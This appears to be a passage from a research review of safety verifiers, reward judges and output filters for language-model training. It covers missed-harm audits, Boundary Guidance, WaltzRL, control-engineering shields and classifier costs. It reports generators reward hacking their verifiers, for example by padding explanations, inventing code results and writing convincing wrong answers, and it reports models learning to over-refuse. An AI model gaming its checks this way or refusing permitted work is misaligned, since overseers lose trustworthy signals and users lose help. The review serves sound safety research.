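The overlap also occurs outside safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges of Jev's type with language models on other grading tasks. On all seven sets of graded answers with ordered scores, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. Longer reasoning changed the language models' overall accuracy by at most half a point. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that a panel of nine frontier judges provides about as much independent evidence as two.

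### What human annotators found

Two annotators labelled 200 Llama responses from the last 50 steps of two probability-reward runs. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 8 of those 60 (13.3%). Lee and colleagues therefore estimate that the reference judges overstate the level of confidently missed harm seven- to nine-fold.

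In the two audited runs, confidently missed harm made up a little over 1% of responses to harmful prompts, as measured by Qwen3Guard. The correction lowers this to roughly one response in 850, but it rests on very few responses, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The table above is more reliable for the direction of change than for the level, and even the direction assumes that the reference judges' errors stayed similar throughout training. The annotators' labels can't test this assumption because they cover only responses from the end of training.

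Qwen3Guard had also rated the other two confirmed misses safe. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of the responses that both judges passed are harmful. Because nearly all late responses are in this group, even this small rate may amount to about as much missed harm as Qwen3Guard correctly detected.

The two annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they did not both call any of the 10 confirmed misses harmful. The final label usually followed one designated annotator. The strong models failed to catch 9 of the 10, but these were responses that at least one annotator had not called harmful either. Much of what these judges miss may therefore be borderline harm that a more precise policy would have to classify as acceptable or harmful.

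### Benchmark scores and the checks around them

In the two training runs with the helpfulness score, the share of harmful HarmBench requests for which Llama produced the harmful content fell from 0.287 to 0.017 and 0.033. The trained models also beat the original Llama in 59.4% and 53.2% of comparisons on ordinary instructions. The results for Qwen were weaker. Its share fell from 0.240 to 0.027 and 0.117, and the trained models won fewer than half of their comparisons.

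The yes-or-no reward also lowered Llama's HarmBench score, to 0.163 and 0.167. A developer who looked only at this benchmark would therefore approve the reward, even though the harm that the verifier confidently missed had risen by more than half. The scores also varied widely between runs and checkpoints. In one Llama run with the helpfulness score, HarmBench success was 0.057 at step 100, 0.110 at step 200 and 0.017 at step 300.

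Over-refusal varied just as much between runs. The original Qwen refused 17.9% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful. After training with the helpfulness score, it refused 70.2% in one run and 26.6% in the other, so a single training run is weak evidence about either kind of error.

From this work, Lee and colleagues developed a validation protocol with four stages:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the judge's question and choose the gate's threshold.
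2. On human-labelled responses, measure whether the judge's confident errors are misses or false alarms, and how many misses other judges share.
3. During training, measure the amount of confidently missed harm with two reference judges. A clear fall passes the test and a clear rise rules the reward out. An unclear change goes to the fourth stage, as does a clear rise under the second reference judge alone.
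4. Have people label a sample of late rollouts, including ones that the judge confidently passed.

If the judge's provider releases a new version, the developer repeats the second and third stages and checks that the threshold still works. Rescoring all 4,324 labelled items cost the researchers 14 cents. If the developer switches to a different judge, it has to repeat all four stages.

The researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other criteria from the same experiments, so the protocol still needs to be tested on a new judge. The human check covered only two of the four uncertain runs. The experiments used small generators, one training algorithm, and adapters, which train only a limited set of added weights, so the balance between concentration and escape could differ in a large model with all its weights trained.

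### A task where the true reward is known

Researchers have to use other fallible judges to estimate how much harm safety verifiers miss. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task, explaining access decisions, for which a program can calculate the true reward. The task involves no harmful text. It can show how different errors in a reward affect training, but not how often safety verifiers make those errors.

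An access rule determines whether an AI agent may take an action, such as emailing a password to a public address. Each case has ten features, including the user's role and the type of data. The generator receives the rules, the case and the decision, and explains in a few sentences which features caused the decision. A program can check all 124,416 possible cases and list every smallest set of features that would guarantee the decision.

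The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with various flawed versions of this reward and also calculated the true reward. Before this training, the model's explanations scored 0.731 on the true reward.

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
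|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, first version | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, second version | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the decision is stated correctly | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

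The first version in the table checks only whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes them insufficient, so padding doesn't lower the score. One explanation late in training cited eight features when three were enough. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, which gives a true score of 0.55, but the flawed verifier scored it 1.00. At the end of one run, this verifier's average score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

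The number of features cited rose from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer watching for unusually long answers would not have noticed the increase.

The verifier that checked only the stated decision failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the decision correctly, so all the rollouts in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the generator no learning signal. Jev's yes-or-no reward had the same problem in most of its groups. The parts of an answer that the verifier ignores can also get worse, because the reward doesn't penalize the decline. In a replication, one run with this decision-only check lost almost as much true quality as the run with padding.

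Training with the language-model judge reached 0.865, about the same as the average of 0.871 with the exact reward. But there was only one run with this judge, and its job was easier than a safety judge's. It only listed the features that an explanation cited, and a program then compared that list with the correct reasons. The result shows that a language model can safely supply part of a reward when its errors rarely change which answer ranks higher, but not that language models can judge harm well enough to be a reward.

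### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a way to predict these outcomes without training a generator. They wrote sets of explanations whose true scores they knew, including precise, partial and padded ones, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. This rate, called the selection error, was 0.504 for the decision-only check, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency check that allowed padding.

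They also recorded whether a verifier scored explanations too high on average, which they call optimistic, or too low. Optimistic verifiers did more damage for the same selection error. In the original experiments, the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx k \cdot s \cdot u$$

where $s$ is the selection error on cases like those in training, $u$ is the share of training steps that carry any signal, and $k$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first padding run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives a loss of 0.207. The actual loss was 0.204.

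The researchers fitted $k$ to these same runs, so the close match is unsurprising. The formula did not carry over to new set-ups. When they repeated the padding experiment 10 times with other software, models and settings, the flawed verifier reduced the true score every time, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.22. The fitted values of $k$ were less than a third as large. The audit can help a developer compare verifiers, but it can't predict how much damage a particular one will do.

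The researchers informally expected the generator to exploit the language-model judge, because early in training the judge scored explanations well above their true value. But the audit showed that the judge's errors rarely changed the ranking and that its scores were slightly too low overall, and the training run did no harm.

A developer could audit a safety verifier in the same way, using pairs such as a scam email and an explanation of how to recognise one. The developer would probably learn little from pairs this obvious, since most verifiers rank them correctly. Pairs close to the boundary of the policy, where Lee and colleagues' annotators disagreed, would be more informative. Even a verifier with a very low selection error could have a serious weakness if all its errors involved one kind of harm.

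### A visual check that made refusals worse

Adding a check to a reward can also add a new error for training to exploit. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, given an image and a question, whether to answer or refuse. Their basic reward compared the words of the response with a reference answer. A second version also used a list of keywords to reward mentions of things in the image, and penalised words that were in neither the list nor the reference.

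A much larger model then judged which responses were reward hacking. Most of its criteria concern needless refusals, stock refusals and unhelpfully cautious answers, so the rate mainly measures over-refusal, the opposite error from missed harm. The visual check raised the rate from 25.5% to 27.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model, and from 16.6% to 20.0%, 14.5% to 17.2% and 11.9% to 14.1% for the three larger models.

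The test had only 320 questions, so the rise for the smallest model is about seven responses and could easily be chance. The rate rose at all four model sizes, which makes the effect more credible, though the models shared the same training and test questions. On questions about charts, a visual check by a language model lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the more reliable verifier, but the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect.

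### Which errors training exploits

Errors that strike at random mostly slow training down. If a verifier has a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, and rewards each output it passes with 1, a harmless response earns $1-f$ on average and a harmful one earns $m$. The difference is

$$(1-f) - m = 1 - f - m$$

If a verifier misses 15% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, the average reward advantage of a harmless response over a harmful one shrinks from 1 to 0.82. Training still favours harmless responses, and the generator can't learn to cause random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on mathematics problems even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%.

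Random errors can still do lasting damage. In the same line of research, another model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. In the access task, misreading each feature 15% of the time left the generator worse than before training. With ten features, that error rate meant about 80% of the explanations contained at least one misreading.

A verifier's systematic errors depend on something in the output, so the generator can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted every correct answer and also any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept calculating properly but stopped improving early, because it already received the full reward. With "python", it learned to write what looked like computer code followed by an invented result,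 and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The researchers explain the difference with two quantities. One is how often the generator already produces the trigger before training. The other is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs containing trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. Common triggers led to collapse when $C$ was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ usually faded during training. Similarly, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that mistaken rewards barely affect training when they fall on outputs that the initial generator is very unlikely to produce.

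The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a verifier will do in training. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low caused training to plateau. One that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results. This means a safety verifier that misses one common style of scam email may do more damage than one that misses several rare styles.

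Systematic false alarms usually only delay training, because the generator can learn to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and went on learning arithmetic. But if a safety verifier flags every answer on some topic, rewording won't help, and the generator may learn to refuse all questions about it.

More accurate judges limit the damage but don't prevent it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics using language-model judges that had no answer key. With a weak judge, the share of one model's answers that were accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%. With the best judge, accuracy held steady, but by the end the judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, up from around a fifth. One of these accepted answers was fluently written but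 gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

These generators exploited their judges' errors more than Lee and colleagues' generators did when trained with Jev's probability as the reward. One reason may be that a generator facing a harmful request can always refuse, which earns the full reward without exploiting any error. A generator that can't solve a mathematics problem has no such option, so it can raise its reward only by making wrong answers more convincing. In the Jev runs, the helpfulness score never applied to harmful prompts, so refusing remained the easiest way to score well on them. The Qwen Team's hybrid reward penalises refusals, which weakens the incentive to refuse.

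## Training the generator for the filter it will face

A developer who knows which filter will check a generator's outputs can train the generator to work well with that filter. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that simply rewarding outputs that the filter passes tends to leave them just under its threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards outputs for scoring far from the threshold on either side. It rewards clearly harmful text as much as clearly harmless text, so the service's safety depends on the filter blocking the harmful text.

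### Why outputs might gather under the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the generator's answer to the bank email request has a harm score of 0.6. Under a pass-or-fail reward, training favours wordings that score below 0.5, but an answer at 0.45 gets the same reward as one at 0.05. If training also rewards helpfulness, and more detail makes an answer both more helpful and more harmful, the answer with the highest total reward has a harm score just under 0.5. If the score is an accurate probability of harm, 45% of the outputs that score 0.45 are harmful, and the filter passes them all.

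This crowding doesn't always happen. Ideal training on a pass-or-fail reward keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions, so it wouldn't gather extra ones near the threshold. A reward of one minus the harm probability, like the one in the Jev experiments, keeps rising as that probability falls towards zero, so it favours outputs further below the threshold. Ball and Haupt present the crowding as the motivation for their method, but they don't measure it in a generator trained to avoid a filter.

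### Why the threshold is the worst place to be

Ball and Haupt treat the generator and its filter as one system. Let $t$ be an output's harm score, $U_0(t)$ the average value of showing outputs with that score, and $U_1(t)$ the average value of blocking them. They assume that $U_0$ never rises with $t$, that $U_1$ never falls, and that the two are equal at the threshold $\tau$. The value of the system's decision is then

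$$U(t) = \max\{U_0(t),\ U_1(t)\}$$

Below $\tau$, showing the output is better but becomes less valuable as $t$ rises. Above $\tau$, blocking is better and becomes more valuable as $t$ rises. $U$ is therefore lowest at $\tau$.

For example, suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and the score is an accurate probability. Then $U_0 = 1-2t$ and $U_1 = 2t-1$, so $U = 2|t-0.5|$, which grows equally in both directions from the threshold. If blocking is instead worth 0 whether or not the output was harmful, $U$ falls to 0 at the threshold and stays there, so a clearly harmful output is worth no more than a borderline one. The theorem covers both cases because it guarantees only that value never falls as the score moves away from the threshold. An equal reward on both sides makes sense only if blocking a scam is worth as much as giving a good answer. Few developers would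 value the two equally, because the user gets nothing useful from a block.

The theorem also requires that outputs with higher scores be more likely to be harmful. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may fail if the verifier is confidently wrong about some type of harm, because training could then produce more of it. Jev's 30 confident misses, for example, would all earn close to the maximum reward.

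### The reward and the experiments

Boundary Guidance adds the distance from the threshold to a helpfulness score $u$ from a separate reward model:

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

The table leaves out $u$ and compares the distance with two simpler safety rewards.

| Response to the bank email request | Harm score | Pass-or-fail reward | One minus the score | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to recognise scams | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
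| Gives parts of a scam email | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Writes the whole scam email | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Moving from 0.45 to 0.05 gains 0.40 under both of the last two rewards. The two rewards differ only for outputs that the filter would block.

Ball and Haupt trained four generators with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta, as both the training reward and the output filter. The 7,880 training prompts included 3,000 ordinary instructions, and most of the rest were harmful requests or attempts to get around safety training. Responses could be at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 English words), so training didn't cover harm that appears late in a long answer.

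GPT-4.1 then rated the filtered system's helpfulness from 1 to 4 and its harmfulness from 0 to 3. Blocked answers automatically received the lowest score on both scales.

| Generator | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
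| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four generators, while helpfulness changed little except in the smallest. But each result comes from one training run, and the results of safety training can vary a lot between runs, as they did in the Jev experiments.

The researchers also trained the generators on the distance alone, without the helpfulness score. The three larger generators did about as well as before, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness on ordinary requests dropped from 3.14 to 1.24, a collapse much like that of the Qwen model trained only on its guard's verdicts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, harmfulness still fell for all four generators, but only the largest became more helpful. The small gains in helpfulness may therefore depend on the judge.

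The method reduced helpfulness much more when the verifier was weak. With ShieldGemma-2B as both reward and filter, the helpfulness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Its harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, still well above the 0.03 that the same generator reached with Llama Guard 2.

Ball and Haupt compare Boundary Guidance only with an untrained generator behind the same filter. They didn't train a generator simply to lower its harm score, so their results can't show that Boundary Guidance is better than ordinary filter-avoidance training.

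### How the generator comes to depend on the filter

As an idealised example of that comparison, suppose an untrained generator writes 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are harmful. Of the harmless outputs, 800 score 0.05 and 100 score 0.45. Of the harmful ones, 70 score 0.95, 20 score 0.45 and 10 score 0.05. The filter blocks any output that scores above 0.5. The table shows the result of ideal training with each safety reward, using a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ and no helpfulness score.

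| Reward | Harmful with the filter off | Blocked with the filter on | Harmful among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.0% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Pass or fail | 3.2% | Almost 0% | 3.2% |
| One minus the score | 1.3% | Almost 0% | 1.3% |
| Distance from 0.5 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 1.3% |

The last two rewards are equally safe with the filter on, because both favour a score of 0.05 over 0.45 to the same degree. But the generator trained on distance is seven times as harmful as the other when the filter is off. It also triggers more blocks when the filter is on, so more users get no answer.

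Real training may turn out better than this. A refusal of a harmful request might score 0.01 and a scam 0.95, which gives the refusal a reward of 0.49 and the scam 0.45. That small difference favours refusing, and the smallest generator did learn to refuse. But the helpfulness score can easily outweigh the difference, because Ball and Haupt add that score to the reward without rescaling it. A scam rated one point more helpful than a refusal would therefore get a much higher total reward.

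One of their own experiments confirms that a generator can learn to write text that the filter is more likely to block. They changed the reward so that, on requests a classifier judged unsafe, a higher harm score always increased the reward. They hoped that the filter would catch blatant harm more easily. For Qwen2.5-14B, the number of test responses that the filter blocked rose from 33 to 305, but the filtered system's harmfulness also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27. Some of the new harmful answers got through the filter, including one with tips for cheating in a mathematics exam.

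It is unclear how far the ordinary version of Boundary Guidance has the same effect, because all the harmfulness scores were measured with the filter on. A blocked answer scores 0 for harm, so a generator that stopped writing scams would get the same score as one that writes scams the filter always catches. On harmful requests, the helpfulness of the two larger Qwen models fell by 0.18 and 0.33 points, which could mean more refusals, more blocks or both.

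The equal reward has one advantage over ordinary avoidance training. A generator rewarded for a low harm score gains 0.90 by turning a scam that scores 0.95 into an equally harmful one that scores 0.05. Under the distance reward, it gains nothing from disguising the scam this way. Boundary Guidance may therefore put less pressure on the generator to find the verifier's blind spots, but it may also leave more open harm for the filter to block, and nobody has measured whether the benefit outweighs the added risk.

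### If the filter fails, changes or disappears

If the filter fails while the service keeps running, users see the generator's unfiltered answers. The service can prevent this by withholding every answer until the filter works again, but then the whole service is down. Developers can't withhold answers from people who have downloaded the model's weights, so Boundary Guidance is a poor choice for an openly released model unless tests show that the model is safe without a filter.

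Small changes to the threshold should matter less after successful training. If almost every output scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 changes few decisions. But Ball and Haupt's general formula rewards an output for its score's distance from the threshold $\tau$ in either direction, so training for a low, cautious threshold favours clearly harmful text. At $\tau = 0.2$, an output that scores 0.05 gets a reward of 0.15, while one that scores 0.95 gets 0.75. Lowering the threshold further strengthens this preference. A developer can avoid the problem by counting the distance only below the threshold and giving blocked outputs the lowest reward.

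Replacing the verifier is riskier than moving the threshold. Text that one verifier scores at 0.95 may score 0.45 on another, and the new filter would then let it through. Ball and Haupt leave the effect of changing the filter to future work. The same problem could arise if the developer removes a category from the filter because it blocks too many harmless requests. The generator may keep writing the harmful answers in that category that used to earn a high reward.

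### Training a second model to correct the first

A second model can explain what is wrong with a bad answer instead of blocking it. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, describes WaltzRL, a method that trains a generator and a feedback model together and keeps both in use after training. Both models started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

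The generator writes an answer. The feedback model reasons about it privately and sets two flags, one for unsafe content and one for over-refusal. If it raises neither flag, the user gets the original answer. Otherwise, the feedback model sends the generator written advice, and the generator revises its answer once. For the bank email, the advice might be to drop the scam text and explain how to spot such messages.

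The generator's reward $R_c$ is 1 if a judge model finds its answer neither unsafe nor over-refusing, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model earns the improvement that its advice produces:

$$R_{\text{improve}} = R_c(\text{revised answer}) - R_c(\text{first answer})$$

Advice that turns a scam into a safe explanation gets a reward of 1, advice that leaves a bad answer bad gets 0, and advice that spoils a good answer gets −1. The flags became less accurate when the reward didn't depend on their being correct, so the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 if both flags matched the judge's labels and by 0 otherwise.

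This fix has a side effect. The feedback model gives advice only after setting a flag, and any flag on a good answer is wrong, so the multiplication cancels the −1. In the first stage of training, when only the feedback model learns, a separate reward for correct flags discourages needless advice. The researchers switch that reward off in the second stage, when both models learn. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, 29.9% of answers triggered feedback after the first stage and 43.1% after the second.

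The table shows how often each system gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The training prompts came from WildJailbreak and the OR-Bench collection, so FORTRESS is the better test of how the systems handle unfamiliar requests.

| System | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, FORTRESS | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
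| Original with a filter | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Generator trained alone | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Trained alone, with a filter | 7.3% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 9.2% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Training the generator alone with the same reward produces most of WaltzRL's improvement on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. The second model helps more on FORTRESS, where it cuts unsafe answers from 22.8% to 6.2%. Adding Llama Guard 4 as an ordinary filter makes answers nearly as safe on FORTRESS, but it raises over-refusal on both sets of harmless requests, while WaltzRL doesn't.

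The feedback model's flags match the judge's labels on only 70.1% of WildJailbreak answers and 60.6% of OR-Bench answers. A filter this inaccurate would block many good answers, but a mistaken flag in WaltzRL only leads to a revision, which may still be good. The content of the advice also matters. When the researchers replaced the advice with a stock sentence based on the correct labels, the original generator still refused 28.2% of OR-Bench requests, apparently because it needs a reason before it will answer a request that looks risky.

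On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the trained feedback model triggered revisions for 6.7% of answers, down from 42.6% before training. Most users would therefore wait only for the check, not for a revision. The training also did little damage to the generator's general ability. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 34.8% to 33.8%, and its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

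Part of WaltzRL's training directly rewards the generator for good first answers. The generator should therefore rely less on the feedback model than a generator that earns full reward for blocked text relies on its filter. But at the end of training, revised answers still scored notably higher than first answers, so removing the feedback model would make the answers worse. The feedback model also learned to advise one particular generator, and Zhang and colleagues leave feedback models that can advise any generator to future work.

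### Shields in control engineering

Engineers faced the problem of dependence earlier, in robots and other machines. In control engineering, a safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Reinforcement learning researchers often call such a filter a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to two litres a second may flow in, so the shield has to act well before the tank overflows, and it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

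When a shield replaces an agent's proposed action, the training program can either penalise the original proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, an unsafe proposal can earn as much as a safe one, so the agent never has to learn the difference. Boundary Guidance treats blocked text similarly. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training whichever reward was used, because even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent stops proposing unsafe actions.

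In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in a simulated navigation task where agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They tested each agent in 1,000 random environments.

| Used during training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
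| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent that had never had one. It had probably learned to head for the goal and let the filter steer it around obstacles. The safety reward prevented most of this loss. One part of it compares the velocity $v$ that the agent proposes with the velocity $v_{\text{safe}}$ that the filter allows:

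$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

This is 0 when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows, with $\sigma$ setting how quickly. The agent therefore loses reward whenever the filter corrects it. Boundary Guidance does the opposite for text above the threshold, increasing the reward as the output becomes more clearly something to block.

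How a developer removes a shield also affects how safely the agent behaves afterward. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, counted safety violations after training, averaged over six tasks. Agents that kept the shield had none, and agents that never had one had 1,023. Agents whose shield was switched off suddenly partway through training had 502. Agents whose shield was applied less and less often had only 5, probably because they experienced the consequences of a few unsafe actions at a time while the shield still blocked the others.

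Penalizing an agent for needing the shield doesn't always prepare it to act without one. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained on a snake game, and some lost 100 points each time the shield blocked an action. When all the agents played without a shield, those that had trained without one did best, possibly because the shield also blocked actions that only might lead to a violation later, which made the penalty harder to learn from.

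Depending on a safety filter, or shield, may do an agent no harm if the filter will always be there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained behind a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best agent that is safe on its own, provided that the same filter stays on. A perfect filter replaces every action that would make a later failure possible, and no others. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training, because the late shield kept interrupting plans that relied on unsafe actions. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) tunes the controller and filter together, because adding a filter to a good controller can leave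 a machine stuck or going in circles.

These results support training a generator for the filter it will face. But a safety verifier for text is far from perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense, and a generator that relies on it inherits its errors.

Blocking is also less safe for agents that act in the world than for chatbots. Refusing to write the bank email harms nobody, but a driving agent that refuses to steer near an obstacle may crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a fallback policy to its filter for language-model agents, which chooses a safe action when the agent's own choice would lead to failure. The paper defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or a user's bank balance falling below the cost of living, rather than by the wording of the agent's output. In simulated driving and shopping, the filter kept agents away from such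 failures without hurting their task performance. It can also work with different agents without access to their weights, so a developer could replace the agent without building a new filter.

Developers can let a text generator write harmful responses during training and penalise them, because no user sees those responses. A robot may need a shield even during training, since a single mistake can break it. Developers can then test the finished text generator with its filter on and off. The difference between the two harm rates shows how much the generator depends on the filter.

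## What verification costs in compute and delay

A training verifier uses compute only during training runs, but a filter uses it on every exchange for as long as the model is in service. Filtering may also keep users waiting, which training does not. Developers therefore tend to train with a large, slow verifier and filter with a small, fast one, and the two don't always agree.

### One training run and one day of service

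Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents for 4,324 verdicts from Jev. At that price, the 76,800 verdicts in one of their training runs would cost about $2.50. A chatbot with a million exchanges a day would need that many verdicts in under two hours and would spend about $32 a day on them.

Judges that reason before answering cost more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, one provider charges $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million tokens written for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. If the model reads 1,000 tokens per training response and writes 300 tokens of reasoning, judging the whole run costs about $10.

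Live exchanges are usually much longer than training prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's Claude.ai and found that they averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. At that length, running the same judge on a million exchanges a day would cost about $1,450 daily, or more than half a million dollars a year.

Each verdict would also take between 0.7 and 1.8 seconds at the speeds OpenRouter lists for two providers. A training program can make up for such delays by scoring many responses at once. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, timed a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a current NVIDIA graphics processor, the B300. The processor took 26.8 milliseconds to write a 14-token verdict when it handled one conversation at a time. With twelve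 at a time, each verdict took about 41 milliseconds, but the processor produced seven times as many per second. A busy chatbot can group its checks too, but each user then waits a little longer.

Using different verifiers for training and filtering can cause trouble even if both score well on benchmarks. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared two guard models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard and one from their own company. Their F1 scores on harmful English prompts were 89.9% and 88.9%. But on a thousand harmless prompts that sound toxic, Qwen3Guard flagged 82.2% and the company's model flagged 7.2%. If a service used the company's model as the reward and Qwen3Guard as the filter, it would block much of what training had encouraged.

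### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the overhead of several generations of one filter. The first generation, from early 2025, used two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Sharma and colleagues trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

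A prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public service. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily have been 50% smaller or larger.

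Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They calculated this from Anthropic's prices and the average lengths above, without measuring a running system. Requests accounted for 97% of the tokens that the two classifiers read, so a cheaper way of checking answers would have saved very little compared with a cheaper way of screening requests.

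The 2025 paper also reports more than 3,000 hours of testing by people who tried to get past the filter. They tested the prototype, so their results provide little evidence about the version with the 0.38% figure.

### Judging an answer together with the request

A classifier that is given only the answer can miss harm that depends on the request. Suppose a user pastes in a fake bank email and asks how to improve it. Without the email, the answer "Move the link up and mention a 24-hour deadline" looks like ordinary editing advice.

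In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the generator writes it, using the earlier conversation as context. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than a rebuilt copy of the 2025 system because a Haiku-sized model now checked answers as well as requests, whereas a smaller model had previously checked the answers.

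To reduce compute use, the researchers added a first classifier that screened all traffic and used about a third as much compute as the second. It sent roughly 10% of exchanges to the second classifier, which made the final decision. A false alarm from the first classifier leads only to another check, so the developer can set that classifier's threshold low without annoying users.

The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of this saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which made the second-stage classifier use three times less compute even when run alone. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8. The first stage still had to read everything, and accounted for 77% of the compute the two-stage system used.

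### A probe for all traffic and an ensemble for the rest

The production system replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe on the generator's activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

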